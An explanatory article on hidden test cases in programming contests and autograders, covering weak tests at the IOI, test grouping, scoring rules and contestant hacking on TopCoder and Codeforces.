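# Hidden tests in programming contests and course autograders, and what they suggest for grading AI coding agents

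## How programs are graded by tests, and why some tests are kept secret

A computer can grade a program by running it on prepared inputs and checking the outputs, without anyone reading the code. Programming contests have worked this way for decades, as have many university courses, where the grading software is called an autograder. Researchers and companies now use the same method to grade coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit code over many steps. In all three settings, the people who set a task usually keep some of the tests secret, because a programmer who can read every test can write a program that passes them and does nothing else.

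The unit of grading is the test case, which consists of one input and either the correct output or a rule for checking the output. A visible test is one the program's author can read before submitting, and a hidden test is one the grader uses but the author cannot read.

Grading programs by running tests on them is about as old as teaching programming. *Automated Evaluation of Computer Programs at Undergraduate Level* (Skūpienė, 2011) starts its history with a system that Hollingsworth described in 1960. In 1965, Forsythe and Wirth described a Stanford system that ran beginners' programs on randomly generated tests, and in 1969 Hext and Winings described one that compiled each program and ran it on two tests without human help. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2016) dates the first International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC),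 for university teams, to 1970, and the first International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary school pupils, to 1989. The term "online judge", for a website that grades submitted programs automatically, dates from 2001.

### From submission to verdict

A task's author prepares the tests before anyone submits a program. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) defines a file layout that contests and teachers use to share tasks. The author supplies a folder of sample data, a folder of secret data, an answer file for each input, and at least one program that solves the task, called the reference solution. Its output usually fills the answer files. The author can also add programs that are wrong on purpose, grouped by how they should fail. If one of them passes all the secret tests, the author knows that a test is missing.

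*CCS System Requirements*, by Clevenger and Niemelä, sets out what software must do to run the ICPC World Finals, and other online judges follow much the same sequence. The judge first compiles the program, translating it into a form the machine can run. It then runs the program on the inputs and, under ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), starts a fresh copy for every test case. Each run has limits on processor time, memory and output size. It also has a limit on ordinary clock time, because a program could otherwise sleep for an hour while using almost no processor time. The judge also stops the program from reading files, opening network connections or launching other programs. Secrecy depends on these restrictions, since an unrestricted program could look for the answer file and copy it.

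The output then goes to a checker. The default checker in Kattis' format compares the output with the answer file word by word, ignores differences in spacing, and can accept decimal numbers within a set tolerance. For tasks with many correct answers, such as "find a shortest route", the task's author writes a custom checker. Its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, is 42 for a correct output and 43 for an incorrect one. Any other code, including the 0 that programs normally return, counts as a fault in the checker, so a crash doesn't accidentally pass or fail a submission.

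The judge finishes by reporting a verdict. Clevenger and Niemelä list Compile Error, Run-Time Error (the program crashed or used too much memory), Time Limit Exceeded, Wrong Answer and Accepted, plus two more for security violations and judge failures. If a task has several test cases, the judge takes them in a fixed order, reports the verdict of the first one that the program fails, and may skip the rest. A team that gets Wrong Answer therefore cannot tell whether its program fails on one rare input or on nearly everything.

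The time limit must be set carefully because it can cause a correct program to be rejected. In Kattis' format, the limit must be at least twice the running time of the slowest example program that should pass, and any example that should be too slow must take at least one and a half times the limit. If the slowest program that should pass takes 1.2 seconds, the limit is 3 seconds (2.4, rounded up to a whole second), and any example that should be too slow must take at least 4.5 seconds.

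### The largest of three numbers

Returning the largest of three numbers is a small task, but it is enough to show how tests go wrong. The only visible test is the input (3, 1, 2), with the correct output 3. Here are four Python programs for the task.

```python
def constant(a, b, c):
    return 3

def first(a, b, c):
    return a

def no_ties(a, b, c):
    if a > b and a > c: return a
    if b > a and b > c: return b
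    return c

def largest(a, b, c):
    best = a
    if b > best: best = b
    if c > best: best = c
    return best
```

All four return 3 on the visible test, and only `largest` is correct. Four hidden tests separate them:

| Hidden test | Correct output | `constant` | `first` | `no_ties` | `largest` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4, 5) | 7 | 3, wrong | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 3 | 3 | 1, wrong | 3 | 3 |
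| (4, 6, 9) | 9 | 3, wrong | 4, wrong | 9 | 9 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 5 | 3, wrong | 5 | 2, wrong | 5 |

`constant` is hardcoded, which means it contains the expected output of a known test instead of computing it. `first` contains no copied answer, and a careless beginner might have written it in good faith, but it still passes the known test without solving the task in general. This is called overfitting, and hardcoding is its extreme form.

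If the grader kept only the first row, it would accept `first`, which is wrong. A wrong program that the tests accept is a false positive, and a set of tests that accepts wrong programs is weak. The second row alone would also be weak. It would accept `constant`, because the answer is 3 again. The first three rows together would still accept `no_ties`, even though they put the largest number in each position once.

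More tests do not necessarily help. If the grader draws all three numbers at random between 1 and a million, `first` is right only about a third of the time, so it has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing ten tests. But `no_ties` fails only when a equals b and both exceed c. The chance that a equals b is one in a million, and c is then smaller about half the time, so `no_ties` fails on about one input in two million. A thousand random tests would catch the bug about once in two thousand attempts. The handwritten test (5, 5, 2) always catches it, but someone has to think of ties to write it.

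Tests can miss errors that nobody anticipated, and some tasks make errors easier to anticipate than others. Skūpienė found hardly any discussion of this weakness in the literature on university courses, and suggests that teachers set simple, familiar assignments whose typical errors they already know. Contest tasks are supposed to be new, so the people who set them don't know the typical errors in advance. Passing tests cannot prove a program correct in either case, a point Skūpienė takes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

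Tests can also reject a correct program, which is called a false negative. Suppose the task's author had written `no_ties` and used it as the reference solution. The answer file for (5, 5, 2) would then hold 2, and the judge would give `largest` a Wrong Answer. A second, independently written solution would probably have exposed the mistake about ties, but Kattis' format requires only one. A time limit that is too tight or a checker that rejects a valid alternative answer also causes false negatives.

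### All or nothing, or points per test

The ICPC counts a problem as solved only if the team's program passes every test case. Of the four programs above, `largest` earns one solved problem and the other three earn nothing. Teams may resubmit, but each wrong attempt adds 20 penalty minutes if they eventually solve the problem. Penalty minutes also include the time taken to reach each solution, and they break ties between teams that solved the same number of problems. The *Official Rules* of ICPC ECNA, a North American regional contest, give the example of a team that solves one problem after 75 minutes and another after 180, with one wrong attempt on the second, for a total of 275 penalty minutes.

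In the classic olympiad model, which Forišek (2006) describes in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, each task is worth 100 points. The task's author divides them among the test inputs, and a contestant earns the points for every input that the program solves within the limits. If each row of the table is worth 25 points, `constant` earns 25, `first` earns 50, `no_ties` earns 75 and `largest` earns 100.

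The 75 seems about right for `no_ties`, but `first` gets half marks even though it contains no idea for solving the task. Forišek writes that under the model's aims, a correct algorithm should beat an incorrect one and small slips should lose only a few points. He found that both aims were violated in practice. Some wrong programs scored far too much, while a correct algorithm with a typing error could score zero. If `largest` still contains a line that prints a debugging message, a strict checker rejects its output on every test, and it scores lower than `constant`.

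Cormack, Munro and colleagues (2006), in *Structure, Scoring and Purpose of Computing Competitions*, make the same complaint, that a nearly correct program may fail every test while one that is completely off track may pass several. They are also dissatisfied with the ICPC's all-or-nothing scoring, because it puts a lot of pressure on contestants who are still learning. The IOI now compromises by putting test cases in groups, and a program normally earns a group's full points only if it passes every test case in the group.

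### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Hidden tests defeat hardcoding with almost no extra effort. `constant` can pass only the hidden tests whose answer is 3, and its author can't hardcode the other answers because the tests are secret. Kattis' help page *My submissions are getting rejected what can I do* lists hardcoded sample data among the possible causes of a rejection.

Kattis also withholds its secret data from users who have honestly tried and failed. Kattis' *Why don't you provide the secret test data?* (2023) argues that no one hands a working programmer a complete set of test data, and that checking a program is typically at least as hard as writing it, so submitting should feel like releasing code to real users. This fairly describes the skill a contest wants to reward, but it is a weaker defence of secrecy in teaching. A bug in released software eventually produces a failing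 input that somebody can study, whereas a rejected user of an online judge may never see one. University courses often take a different approach, and Skūpienė describes some that show students the failed test and let them fix their programs and resubmit.

However, once a student has been shown that the input (5, 5, 2) should give 5, rerunning that test no longer distinguishes a repaired program from one with a special case for (5, 5, 2). Cormack and colleagues describe a trade-off between the opportunity to learn from a wrong submission and the opportunity to repair it for credit. They consider letting contestants see a test case if they give up the right to resubmit, but note that this choice would add an element of strategy that has little to do with programming.

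Keeping tests secret also hides errors in the tests themselves, a problem that gets less attention. ICPC teams may report an error in the test data, but they cannot read the data, so their only evidence is a verdict that looks wrong. The World Finals run a second, independent judging system in parallel, and staff compare the two sets of verdicts. This catches a malfunction in one system, but it would not catch the answer file that gives 2 for (5, 5, 2), because both systems load the same files.

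The simplest remedy is to publish the tests afterwards. Under the 2026 rules of the IOI, contestants and team leaders receive the test cases after each competition day and can check the grades, and team leaders can appeal. An olympiad can do this because it sets new tasks every year. If an online judge published the tests for a task it keeps open for years, later users could hardcode the answers.

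### Four things a grader can vary

Graders can choose how much to reveal about the tests, how many times a programmer may submit, who writes the tests, and whether to add more tests after submission.

Even contests of the same type differ in what they show about test results. Under Far Eastern Federal University's *ACM competition rules*, a contestant learns the number of the first failed test, while under CERC's *General rules*, for the 2025 Central European regional contest, the team learns only the type of failure. ORAC, an Australian training site, gives a verdict for every test case but shows the program's output only on the sample cases. Under Olympiads.ru's *Qualification contest rules*, participants see the results for some of the tests immediately and the rest after the round ends. The IOI reports a score for each group of tests. If a group is not fully solved, it also reports one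 test case's number and type of failure, but never its contents.

The number of attempts matters because each verdict gives away some information about the hidden tests. A contestant can submit a program that crashes if the first number of the input is above 500,000 and runs forever otherwise. The verdict reveals which half of the range contains the hidden number, and twenty such submissions, each halving the remaining range, can identify any number between one and a million. The ICPC discourages guessing with penalty minutes. The IOI allows at most 50 submissions per task and, except in the last 15 minutes, one per minute. It also bans reverse engineering the test data, using a criterion close to a working definition of overfitting: the contestant has cheated only if the submitted program would solve significantly fewer test cases on an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different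 random seed.

Usually the task's author or a jury writes the tests, and every contestant faces the same ones. But university autograders often generate tests at random, so two students may face different sets. On contest sites such as TopCoder and Codeforces, contestants write inputs, called hacks, to break each other's programs.

Adding tests after submission is the most delicate of the four, since it can take away a result a contestant already has. The IOI permits it only when the data in the grading system differ significantly from what its scientific committee intended before the contest, for instance because somebody uploaded the wrong files. The ICPC's software must be able to rejudge a chosen set of submissions, and Clevenger and Niemelä require that staff can preview the new verdicts before committing to them. At the IOI, a successful appeal can lead the jury to regrade every submission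 to a task, which may raise or lower any contestant's score.

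## The International Olympiad in Informatics: wrong programs that scored well

Before 1994, according to the IOI's archive, a human evaluator sat at each contestant's computer, typed in the test data and checked the output on the screen. At the first olympiad, in 1989, contestants also had to justify their algorithm in writing. Verhoeff (2006), in *The IOI is (not) a Science Olympiad*, recalls that the organisers soon dropped this requirement because the pupils had few ways to express such arguments and grading them took too much work. From 1994 grading was automatic, and a contestant's score depended only on how the program behaved on a fixed list of inputs, four to eight per task at first and 20 or more by 2005.

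### Easy to find, easy to write and wrong

Forišek, a former gold medallist, went through every competition task from 2003, 2004 and 2005 looking for wrong algorithms that were easy to find, easier to program than a correct one, and worth far more points on the real test inputs than they deserved. He found one for each of four tasks.

| Task | What the wrong program does | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
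| artemis (2004) | Tries rectangles one after another and prints the best one found just before time runs out | 80 |
| farmer (2004) | Follows a simple rule and flips a coin when the rule gives no answer | 90 or more |
| hermes (2004) | Takes the shorter option at every step, then retries with one step reversed | 45 |
| rectangle (2005) | Makes two heaps equal whenever it can | 70 |

For most of these tasks, Forišek knew that contestants had submitted similar or identical programs. In some cases he also knew of correct but slow programs that had scored much less. Four tasks is a minimum, because he found only wrong programs that he came up with himself. After writing most of his article, he learned that another researcher had found many high-scoring wrong programs for a fifth task, Phidias.

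Two of the four tasks, rectangle and hermes, failed because the jury chose poor inputs when it could have chosen better ones. Better inputs would hardly have helped with the other two, artemis and farmer.

In the task rectangle, the program plays a game with two heaps of tokens. On each turn a player picks one heap and removes at most half of its tokens, and a player who cannot move loses. A program that has made the heaps equal can copy each of its opponent's moves in the other heap, so it never runs out of moves first. But it can't always make them equal. With heaps of 6 and 2, a player can reduce the larger heap to 5, 4 or 3, but not to 2. The only winning move is to reduce it to 5, and the equal-heaps rule doesn't help a program find that move. A correct program finds such moves from a pattern in the binary forms of the two heap sizes.

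The jury's heaps were similar in size in almost every test, so the wrong program could make them equal on its first move and then copy its opponent's moves. It solved all the large inputs and failed only on several small ones that the jury had written by hand. A few large tests with heaps of very different sizes would have exposed the error.

The jury made a simpler mistake with hermes, in which a postman walks through a grid and must reach the same row or column as each point in a list, in order. The task statement said that half of the inputs would have up to 80 points, but those inputs never had more than 20. Inputs that short were too simple to expose the errors of a program that is right at nearly every step.

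### A coin flip worth half marks

The input for the task farmer consists of points joined into closed rings and open strips. The program must choose Q points with as many links between them as possible. A complete ring of 5 points has 5 links, while 5 consecutive points in a strip or a larger ring have only 4.

Suppose the rings have 5, 6 and 7 points. If Q is 11, the program can take the rings of 5 and 6 whole and get 11 links. If Q is 10, no combination of whole rings fits exactly, so the best it can do is take the ring of 5 and five neighbouring points from another ring, for 5 + 4 = 9 links. Whenever the rings together hold more than Q points, the answer is either Q or Q − 1, and the only difficulty is telling which. A correct program does this by recording which totals whole rings can add up to.

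When the rings hold more than Q points, Forišek's program flips a coin instead. Otherwise it takes all the rings and fills up from the longest strips, which is correct. Its expected score is therefore at least 50 out of 100, whatever inputs the jury chooses. On the 2004 inputs its expected score was 90, so only about 20 of the 100 points depended on the coin.

The organisers knew that some rules of thumb scored well on the problem Farmer, so they sensibly picked inputs on which the ones they knew of did badly. None of them had noticed that the answer was nearly always one of two numbers. A program that guesses between the two at random is right about half the time, whichever inputs are chosen, so the choice of inputs could not guard against it.

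In the task artemis, a program must find a rectangle that contains exactly T of N given points. So many rectangles qualify that a program trying them one by one usually finds one before time runs out. Forišek writes that the committee knew this and used the task anyway. To lower the score of one known program of this kind, the committee raised the limit on N. Several contestants had correct algorithms that were slightly slower than the best one, and these were too slow for the larger inputs. They scored about 40 points, half of what the wrong program got.

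Forišek thinks the task could have been saved by asking instead how many smallest valid rectangles there are. A program that stops early can't determine this number.

### What the tests for Phidias missed

The task in Phidias, also from 2004, was to find how to cut a marble slab into plates of given sizes with the least waste. Wouter van Leeuwen regraded the submissions for a master's thesis in 2005, and Verhoeff reports the results. The official tests had caught 104 programs that printed at least one wrong answer. Van Leeuwen found another 57 incorrect programs, so the tests had missed more than a third of the 161 wrong programs.

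Some contestants' programs, for example, considered cuts only at multiples of a plate's width or height. With plates 2 and 3 wide, such a program never tries a cut at position 5, although one plate of each width side by side would fill that space exactly. This makes no difference on most inputs.

Van Leeuwen's regrading cut the total number of points awarded from 15,795 to 7,845, and the number of full scores from 76 to 48. The total fell partly because he gave zero to every incorrect program. The official tests had caught 104 of these programs but let 89 of them keep some points. He argued that the test results gave no good reason to rank one wrong program above another. A reader who favors partial marks can reject this policy and still accept his finding that the official tests missed 57 incorrect programs.

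The tests also scored some programs too low, giving them 60 points when, according to Verhoeff, there were good reasons to give them 100. Most of the inputs meant to check speed were close to the maximum size, which was slightly too large for one combination of programming language and method.

Van Leeuwen did the same for Median, a task from 2000. He sorted the programs by algorithm, read the source code, wrote new tests and examined logs of how the programs behaved. The official tests had caught 99 wrong programs and missed 10, or about 9%, compared with about 35% on Phidias. Two tasks are too few to show what is typical, particularly since he picked Phidias because it had been the easiest task of its year.

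### Tasks that no set of tests can grade

Besides Farmer, Forišek gives two other tasks, both well known in computer science, for which he argues that no jury can prepare good inputs in advance.

In one task, the program must print the smallest number of colours needed to colour a planar graph, which is a set of points joined by lines that never cross, so that joined points always differ in colour. A graph without lines needs one colour, and it is easy to check whether two are enough. The four-colour theorem guarantees that four always are. In every other case the answer is 3 or 4, so a program that picks between them at random will, on average, solve at least half of any set of tests.

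The other is to count how often a short text occurs in a long one. The Rabin-Karp algorithm computes a hash of the short text, a number that is always the same for equal texts and nearly always different for unequal ones. It compares this hash with the hash of every stretch of the same length in the long text. When the hashes are equal, it compares the texts letter by letter. A lazy programmer can skip the letter-by-letter comparison and count every pair of equal hashes as a match.

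The shortened program is simpler and faster but incorrect, and tests will almost never show the error. If the hash takes a billion values and behaves like a random number, a text with a million positions produces a false match about once in a thousand tests. An input that causes a false match with one hash function is harmless to another, and the jury writes its tests before it knows which function a contestant will use.

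Forišek considers programs that fail once in a long while among the worst nightmares in practice, and he worries that giving them full marks encourages students to write them. The worry is fair if a program's hash function is fixed, because anyone who reads the code can construct an input that makes it fail every time. That is one reason he suggests letting contestants read each other's programs and propose inputs, as TopCoder did. I would be less strict about his other variant, in which the program picks its hash function at random on each run. Such a program has a tiny chance of error on every valid input, and the programmer can make that chance even smaller.

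He also lists three warning signs that a task may be unsuitable for testing:

1. The set of correct answers is large. This is the trouble with artemis, where a random search soon finds one.
2. The program prints only a value that depends on the best solution, and a random solution gives nearly the same value. In farmer, the value is Q or Q − 1.
3. Somebody knows a wrong method that usually solves a random input within the limits. This is the case with text search.

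The third sign is the hardest to deal with. A jury can write inputs that break the one wrong method it knows, but in Forišek's experience contestants will submit variations of that method that solve all or almost all of those inputs.

Perfect grading is out of reach even for well-chosen tasks, for a more general reason. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. This result doesn't apply to contest tasks, because they have a finite number of valid inputs, but Forišek sketches a proof that checking solutions to them is still hard. The proof adds a few lines to the start of the reference solution. These lines read the first n bits of the input as true or false values for n variables and substitute them into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program prints a wrong answer and stops.

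This program is correct exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true. A grader that could always tell correct programs from incorrect ones could therefore determine whether any given formula can be made true. This problem is called SAT, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. If the formula has 60 variables and only one choice of values makes it true, a random input triggers the bug about once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts.

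Contestants don't plant formulas in their programs, so this is weak evidence of how often tests miss wrong programs in practice. But ordinary bugs can work the same way, as the one in `no_ties` did.

### Test groups and what they cost

The IOI now groups its tests, which partly remedies the problem of wrong programs scoring well. Forišek describes test groups as common practice in the Polish Olympiad in Informatics, and the IOI used them for several tasks when Poland hosted it in 2005.

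Suppose a task has 20 test cases and a program guesses between two possible answers on each. If every test case is worth 5 points, its expected score is 50. If the jury instead forms four groups of five, worth 25 points each, the program earns a group's points only by guessing all five answers correctly. The chance of that is 1/32, so the expected score falls to 4 × 25 × 1/32, or about 3 points, and the program scores zero about 88% of the time.

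Small groups of runs do much less to limit the points a program can get by guessing. Verhoeff notes that many cases at the 2005 olympiad consisted of only two runs, and a program that guessed by coin flip would still expect 25 points out of 100 when runs are grouped in pairs.

Groups also punish small bugs. Here are the scores for the same 20 test cases, using a correct algorithm with a slip in it for comparison:

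| Program | 20 separate tests | Four groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin on every test | 50 expected | about 3 expected |
| Correct algorithm, fails one test | 95 | 75 |
| Correct algorithm, fails one test in each group | 80 | 0 |
| Correct | 100 | 100 |

The case in the third row is quite likely. Forišek recommends bundling large random inputs with small tricky ones, so that every group contains an input on which a rule of thumb fails. In rectangle, for instance, the jury would have put a few handwritten lopsided heaps into each group of large inputs. But if the tricky inputs all test the same special case, a contestant who forgets that case loses every group. Forišek acknowledges that a minor bug may lose a contestant even more points under this scheme than before.

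He preferred a different design, which he offered for discussion. The jury would write a correctness set of 10 fairly small inputs and an efficiency set of at least 20. Only the efficiency set would earn points, and only for programs that solved the whole correctness set. On larger inputs a program could crash or run out of time, but it could never print a wrong answer. During the contest, contestants would see whether they passed each input in the correctness set, but not the inputs themselves. An honest contestant would therefore learn of a typing error in time to fix it. A coin-flipping program would pass all ten inputs only about once in a thousand attempts.

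### How much of the ranking was chance

*Random Factors in IOI 2005 Test Case Scoring* (Cormack, 2006) estimates how much contestants' rankings would have changed if the jury had written a different, equally reasonable set of tests. The 2005 olympiad had 295 contestants and six tasks, four with 20 test cases and two with 24.

He treated these test cases as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar ones. Using a technique called the bootstrap, he then drew new sets from the real test cases 100 times, allowing repeats within a set, and recalculated everyone's score and rank each time. To compare ranks across the field, he converted them to a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

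The typical error was 0.11 on this scale, so a contestant's true position has a 95% probability of being within about 0.22 of the official one. A contestant who came 74th, at the line between silver and bronze, could have belonged anywhere from about 55th to 95th. For most medallists, the interval included a medal boundary. It included the line between gold and silver for 35% of gold medallists and 25% of silver medallists, and another 40% of silver medallists could not be distinguished from bronze medallists.

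These figures leave out other kinds of luck, such as which tasks the committee chose or how a contestant felt that day. They also leave out the kind of error that van Leeuwen found. Cormack's method reuses only tests that the jury wrote, so a wrong program that passes all of them passes in every sample. He couldn't compute an error for perfect scores.

He also changed the balance between easy and hard tests. In 2005, half of each task's tests used small inputs and half used large ones. Halving the number of easy tests, or of hard tests, shifted the ranking by less than chance did. Removing either kind entirely shifted it by nearly three times as much. He concluded that juries should focus on adding new kinds of tests, since adding more of the same kind changes little.

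Finally, Cormack split each task's tests into an easy group and a hard group and gave a program one point for each group it passed in full, so scores across the six tasks could range from 0 to 12. The top scores were still spread out enough to award medals, but 95 contestants, about a third, scored zero. In his view, partial marks only hide this problem under random noise, because the tasks were too hard to separate the weaker contestants. He proposed moving a third of the existing tests into a new category that about 80% of contestants could solve.

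### Automatic scores against a human marker

Skūpienė (2009), in *Credibility of automated assessment in Lithuanian informatics Olympiads*, was the first to compare grouped and separate tests with a person's judgement on the same programs, using one task from the final round of the 2008 Lithuanian olympiad. The English abstract mentions 160 programs that a human evaluator also assessed, but the Lithuanian summary gives 153, and its percentages fit that number.

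Skūpienė sorted the programs by the algorithm they attempted. Some were incorrect because they were unfinished, guessed at random or relied on a rule of thumb. Others handled only particular cases. The rest used a correct method, either an exhaustive search or a faster technique called dynamic programming. The algorithm limits how high a score a program deserves, but a program with a good algorithm can still deserve a low score if it has enough mistakes.

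| | Separate tests | Grouped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scored more than the algorithm deserved | 29 | 6 |
| Scored far more than it deserved | 8 | 3 |

Scoring tests separately gave 19% of the programs too many points, and the 8 worst cases could have distorted the final results. Grouping the tests cut that share to 4% but left 3 of those 8 cases. Skūpienė warns that programs using rules of thumb may still get too many points.

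She also found 12 good solutions that lost points through a very small mistake. Most of them used exhaustive search, which less experienced contestants tend to choose, and lost relatively little. One contestant who used dynamic programming swapped two indices in one place and lost 80% of the points. Grouping lowered scores overall, as expected, but she doesn't think it made such unfair losses much more likely. I find that reassuring, but the evidence is only a dozen programs for one task. She recommends switching to groups and finding ways to prevent the remaining errors, such as more feedback during the contest or a compulsory written description of the solution.

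### Subtasks and feedback under the 2025 and 2026 rules

The IOI now divides every task into subtasks, each with its own group of test cases. According to *ISC procedures and policies* (Łącki, 2022), the olympiad's International Scientific Committee marks down proposed tasks that don't allow enough varied subtasks. It also tries to set at least one task each day on which it expects every contestant to solve some subtask, which partly addresses Cormack's complaint about the bottom third.

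Under the IOI's 2025 rules, a submission's score for a subtask is normally its lowest score on any test case in that subtask. The contestant keeps the best result for each subtask across all submissions. If one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70. The 2026 rules keep this system but change the rounding slightly.

Keeping the best result protects contestants from the harshest effect of grouping, because they can fix a small bug and resubmit, but it also gives a guessing program more chances. Suppose the coin-flipping program from the earlier example makes new flips on each submission and the contestant uses all 50 permitted submissions. The chance of getting a group of five right at least once rises from 3% to about 80%, and the expected score rises from 3 points to about 80. With ten test cases in each group the expected score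 falls to about 5, and with twenty it is almost zero. So a jury that allows this many attempts needs much larger groups than Forišek's example suggests. The committee can also rerun submissions, and the latest result then replaces the earlier one, so a contestant may lose points gained by a lucky guess.

For an unsolved subtask, the IOI reports only one test case, the first of those with the lowest score. Under the *Contest Rules* for the 2026 European Junior Olympiad in Informatics (EJOI), contestants also see results for the test cases before that one. The Baltic olympiad (BOI) showed a single outcome for each subtask in 2026.

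Juries have also become more systematic about checking their own tests. *Pisek* (Mareš and Skýpala, 2025) presents software that runs a set of correct and deliberately wrong programs and compares their scores with what the jury expected. It can also check that each subtask has a program that solves it and the easier ones leading up to it, but no others. An equal-heaps program in such a set would have shown before the contest that the tests for rectangle were too weak. The software would have helped less with farmer, because the organisers had already tested the wrong methods they knew.

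Under the policy Łącki sets out, the committee doesn't normally change the tests or regrade just because an incorrect program scored points through weak tests or lucky guesses. Contestants may even submit a program that they know fails on many valid inputs and hope that the jury left those inputs out, as long as the contestants didn't work out the gap from the test data. Code that recognises one particular test case, for instance by checking for an input of exactly 31,337 numbers whose third number is 42, counts as cheating or at least highly suspicious. A contestant who submitted the equal-heaps program today would be within the rules and would keep the points it earned.

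## TopCoder and Codeforces: contestants who break each other's programs

The jury writes all the tests at the IOI, but TopCoder and Codeforces, two websites that run short rated contests, also get tests from the contestants, which is the approach Forišek had in mind for text search. After submitting their own programs, contestants may read their rivals' code and write inputs meant to break it.

### A TopCoder match

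TopCoder's guide for competitors divides a Single Round Match, the site's regular contest, into three phases. The coding phase usually lasts 75 minutes, and everyone gets three problems. A problem starts to lose value when the contestant opens it, according to the formula

points = M × (0.3 + 0.7 × T² / (10 × t² + T²))

where M is the problem's maximum value, T is the length of the coding phase and t is the time the contestant took. In a one-hour phase, a contestant who needs 22.7 minutes for a 500-point problem gets 293.95 points. These points are provisional, because the site hasn't yet run the program on its hidden tests.

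After a five-minute break, the 15-minute challenge phase begins. Contestants compete in rooms, and each can now read the code of everyone else in their room. Anyone who spots a mistake can challenge the program with a test case. If the program returns the wrong result, the challenger gains 50 points and the program's author loses all the points for that problem. If it returns the right result, the challenger loses 25 points. Contestants with scores below zero may not challenge, and nobody can break the same submission twice. Authors can't repair broken programs because the coding phase is over.

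The site then runs its system tests, an extensive set of test cases, on every submission that no one has successfully challenged. A program scores zero if it gives a wrong answer or takes two seconds or more on any test. The site also adds every successful challenge to the system tests, so an input that a contestant wrote to break one program can cause programs in other rooms to fail.

This works only if contestants can read each other's code in a few minutes. TopCoder rejects code deliberately written to hide what it does. It also cuts a problem's value to 20% for contestants who pad their programs with too much unused code. As a guideline, it allows 300 characters of unused code or 30% of the program, whichever is greater.

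### A Codeforces round

Mike Mirzayanov, who created Codeforces, let contestants attack each other's programs while others were still coding. He called these attacks hacks, partly because "challenge" translates badly into Russian and partly because he thought TopCoder might want that word for itself. Under the rules he posted, a round lasts two hours, has five problems and splits the contestants at random into rooms of about 40.

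During the round, Codeforces runs each submission only on a small set of tests called pretests. According to the site's original description of the format, a problem usually has 2 to 10 pretests, which typically leave out the largest inputs and the corner cases. If a program fails, the contestant sees the verdict and the number of the first failed pretest. A program that passes them all earns provisional points, which fall by 1/250 of the problem's value every minute and by 50 points for each earlier attempt, but never below 30% of the value.

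A contestant who has passed the pretests may lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit in exchange for seeing the code of others in the room who solved it. The contestant can then try to hack one of those programs by entering an input meant to break it, or by submitting a small program that generates one. If the input violates the limits in the problem statement, the site ignores the attempt without penalty. Otherwise, it runs the target program on the input. A successful hack earns 100 points, and an unsuccessful one loses 50.

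The victim learns about the hack but doesn't see the input. Unless they have locked the problem, they may fix the program and resubmit it, and the site then runs it on the pretests plus the hidden input that broke it. Suppose a contestant solves a 1,000-point problem after 10 minutes, for 960 points. A rival hacks the program, and the contestant submits a correct version at minute 40. It earns 790 points, after deductions of 160 for time and 50 for the failed submission. Without the hack, the wrong version would probably have failed the system tests after the round and earned nothing, so an early hack can help its victim.

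After the round, the site runs the full set of tests on each contestant's last program that passed the pretests, unless someone hacked it. qwexd's guide to hacking explains that Educational Rounds and rounds for lower-rated contestants (Divisions 3 and 4) have no hacking during the contest. They have a 12-hour open hacking phase afterward, when anyone can copy anyone else's code and try to break it.

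| | TopCoder | Codeforces, during the round | Codeforces, open hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 15 minutes after coding ends | Any time after locking the problem | 12 hours after the round |
| Whose code | Own room | Own room | Everyone's |
| Successful attempt | +50 | +100 | 0 |
| Failed attempt | −25 | −50 | 0 |
| Can the victim repair the program? | No | Yes, unless locked | No |

### When an attempt pays

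If a challenge on TopCoder succeeds with probability p, it gains 50p − 25(1 − p) = 75p − 25 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one third. Codeforces doubles both the reward and the penalty, so the average gain doubles and the break-even point stays the same. A contestant who is only half sure should still try, since the average gain is 12.5 points on TopCoder and 25 on Codeforces.

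How often that condition holds varies widely between problems. TopCoder's *Round Overview* of one match reports that many contestants in the lower division rounded down instead of up on the easiest problem, and 98 of 233 submissions were wrong. Someone with an input that broke all 98 could have challenged programs in that division without reading them and gained an average of about 6.5 points per attempt. TopCoder's *Round Overview* of another match reports that only 24 of 190 submissions to the easiest problem were wrong, so the same strategy would have lost about 15.5 points per attempt.

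The calculation treats each attempt as separate, but programs in a room often share a mistake. If five programs use the same doubtful shortcut, one attempt shows whether the other four will break as well. On TopCoder, a successful first attempt can then lead to 250 points in total, while a failed one loses 25. The attempt gains points on average if its chance of success is above 1 in 11 and no rival breaks the other four programs first.

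On Codeforces, locking raises the success rate a contestant needs to break even on hacking. Suppose a contestant thinks there is a 10% chance that their own program is wrong, and that in half of those cases a rival would hack it in time for a repair worth 790 points. By locking, the contestant loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 790, or about 40 points on average. To make up for that loss, they need a success rate of about 60% if they make one hack, or about 42% if they make three. These figures leave out the time spent reading code instead of solving another problem.

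Contestants also care about their place in the ranking, and a gamble that loses points on average can make sense if it's the only way to win. In the match with 24 wrong submissions, the contestant Yarin was within 50 points of first place in the final seconds of the challenge phase. He challenged a program, the challenge failed, and he finished third. In the other match, a first-time competitor lost third place because of a mistaken challenge.

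### A million attempts

Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected the record of hacking on Codeforces up to November 2024. Hacking attempts were made in 1,647 of the site's 1,928 contests. Of the 1,002,339 attempts, 393,382 succeeded. The paper gives the success rate as 42.1%, but its counts give 39.2%. It reports 39.2% as the share of unsuccessful hacks, so the two figures may have been swapped. But its breakdown of successful hacks also adds up to 42.1%, so a simple swap doesn't fully explain the discrepancy.

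Another 15.4% of attempts used invalid inputs, which the site never ran, and 3.2% ended in other ways, such as a generator that crashed. About half of the attempts that ran succeeded, whichever figure is right. That is well above one third, but it doesn't show that hacking earns points half the time, because the data mix rounds that award points for hacks with open hacking phases that don't.

Most successful hacks made the program print a wrong answer. These made up 31.4% of all attempts, while 9.1% made the program exceed the time limit and 1.6% caused other failures, such as a crash or too much memory use. Hort and Moonen note that a contestant often needs an input as large as the problem allows to make a program run out of time.

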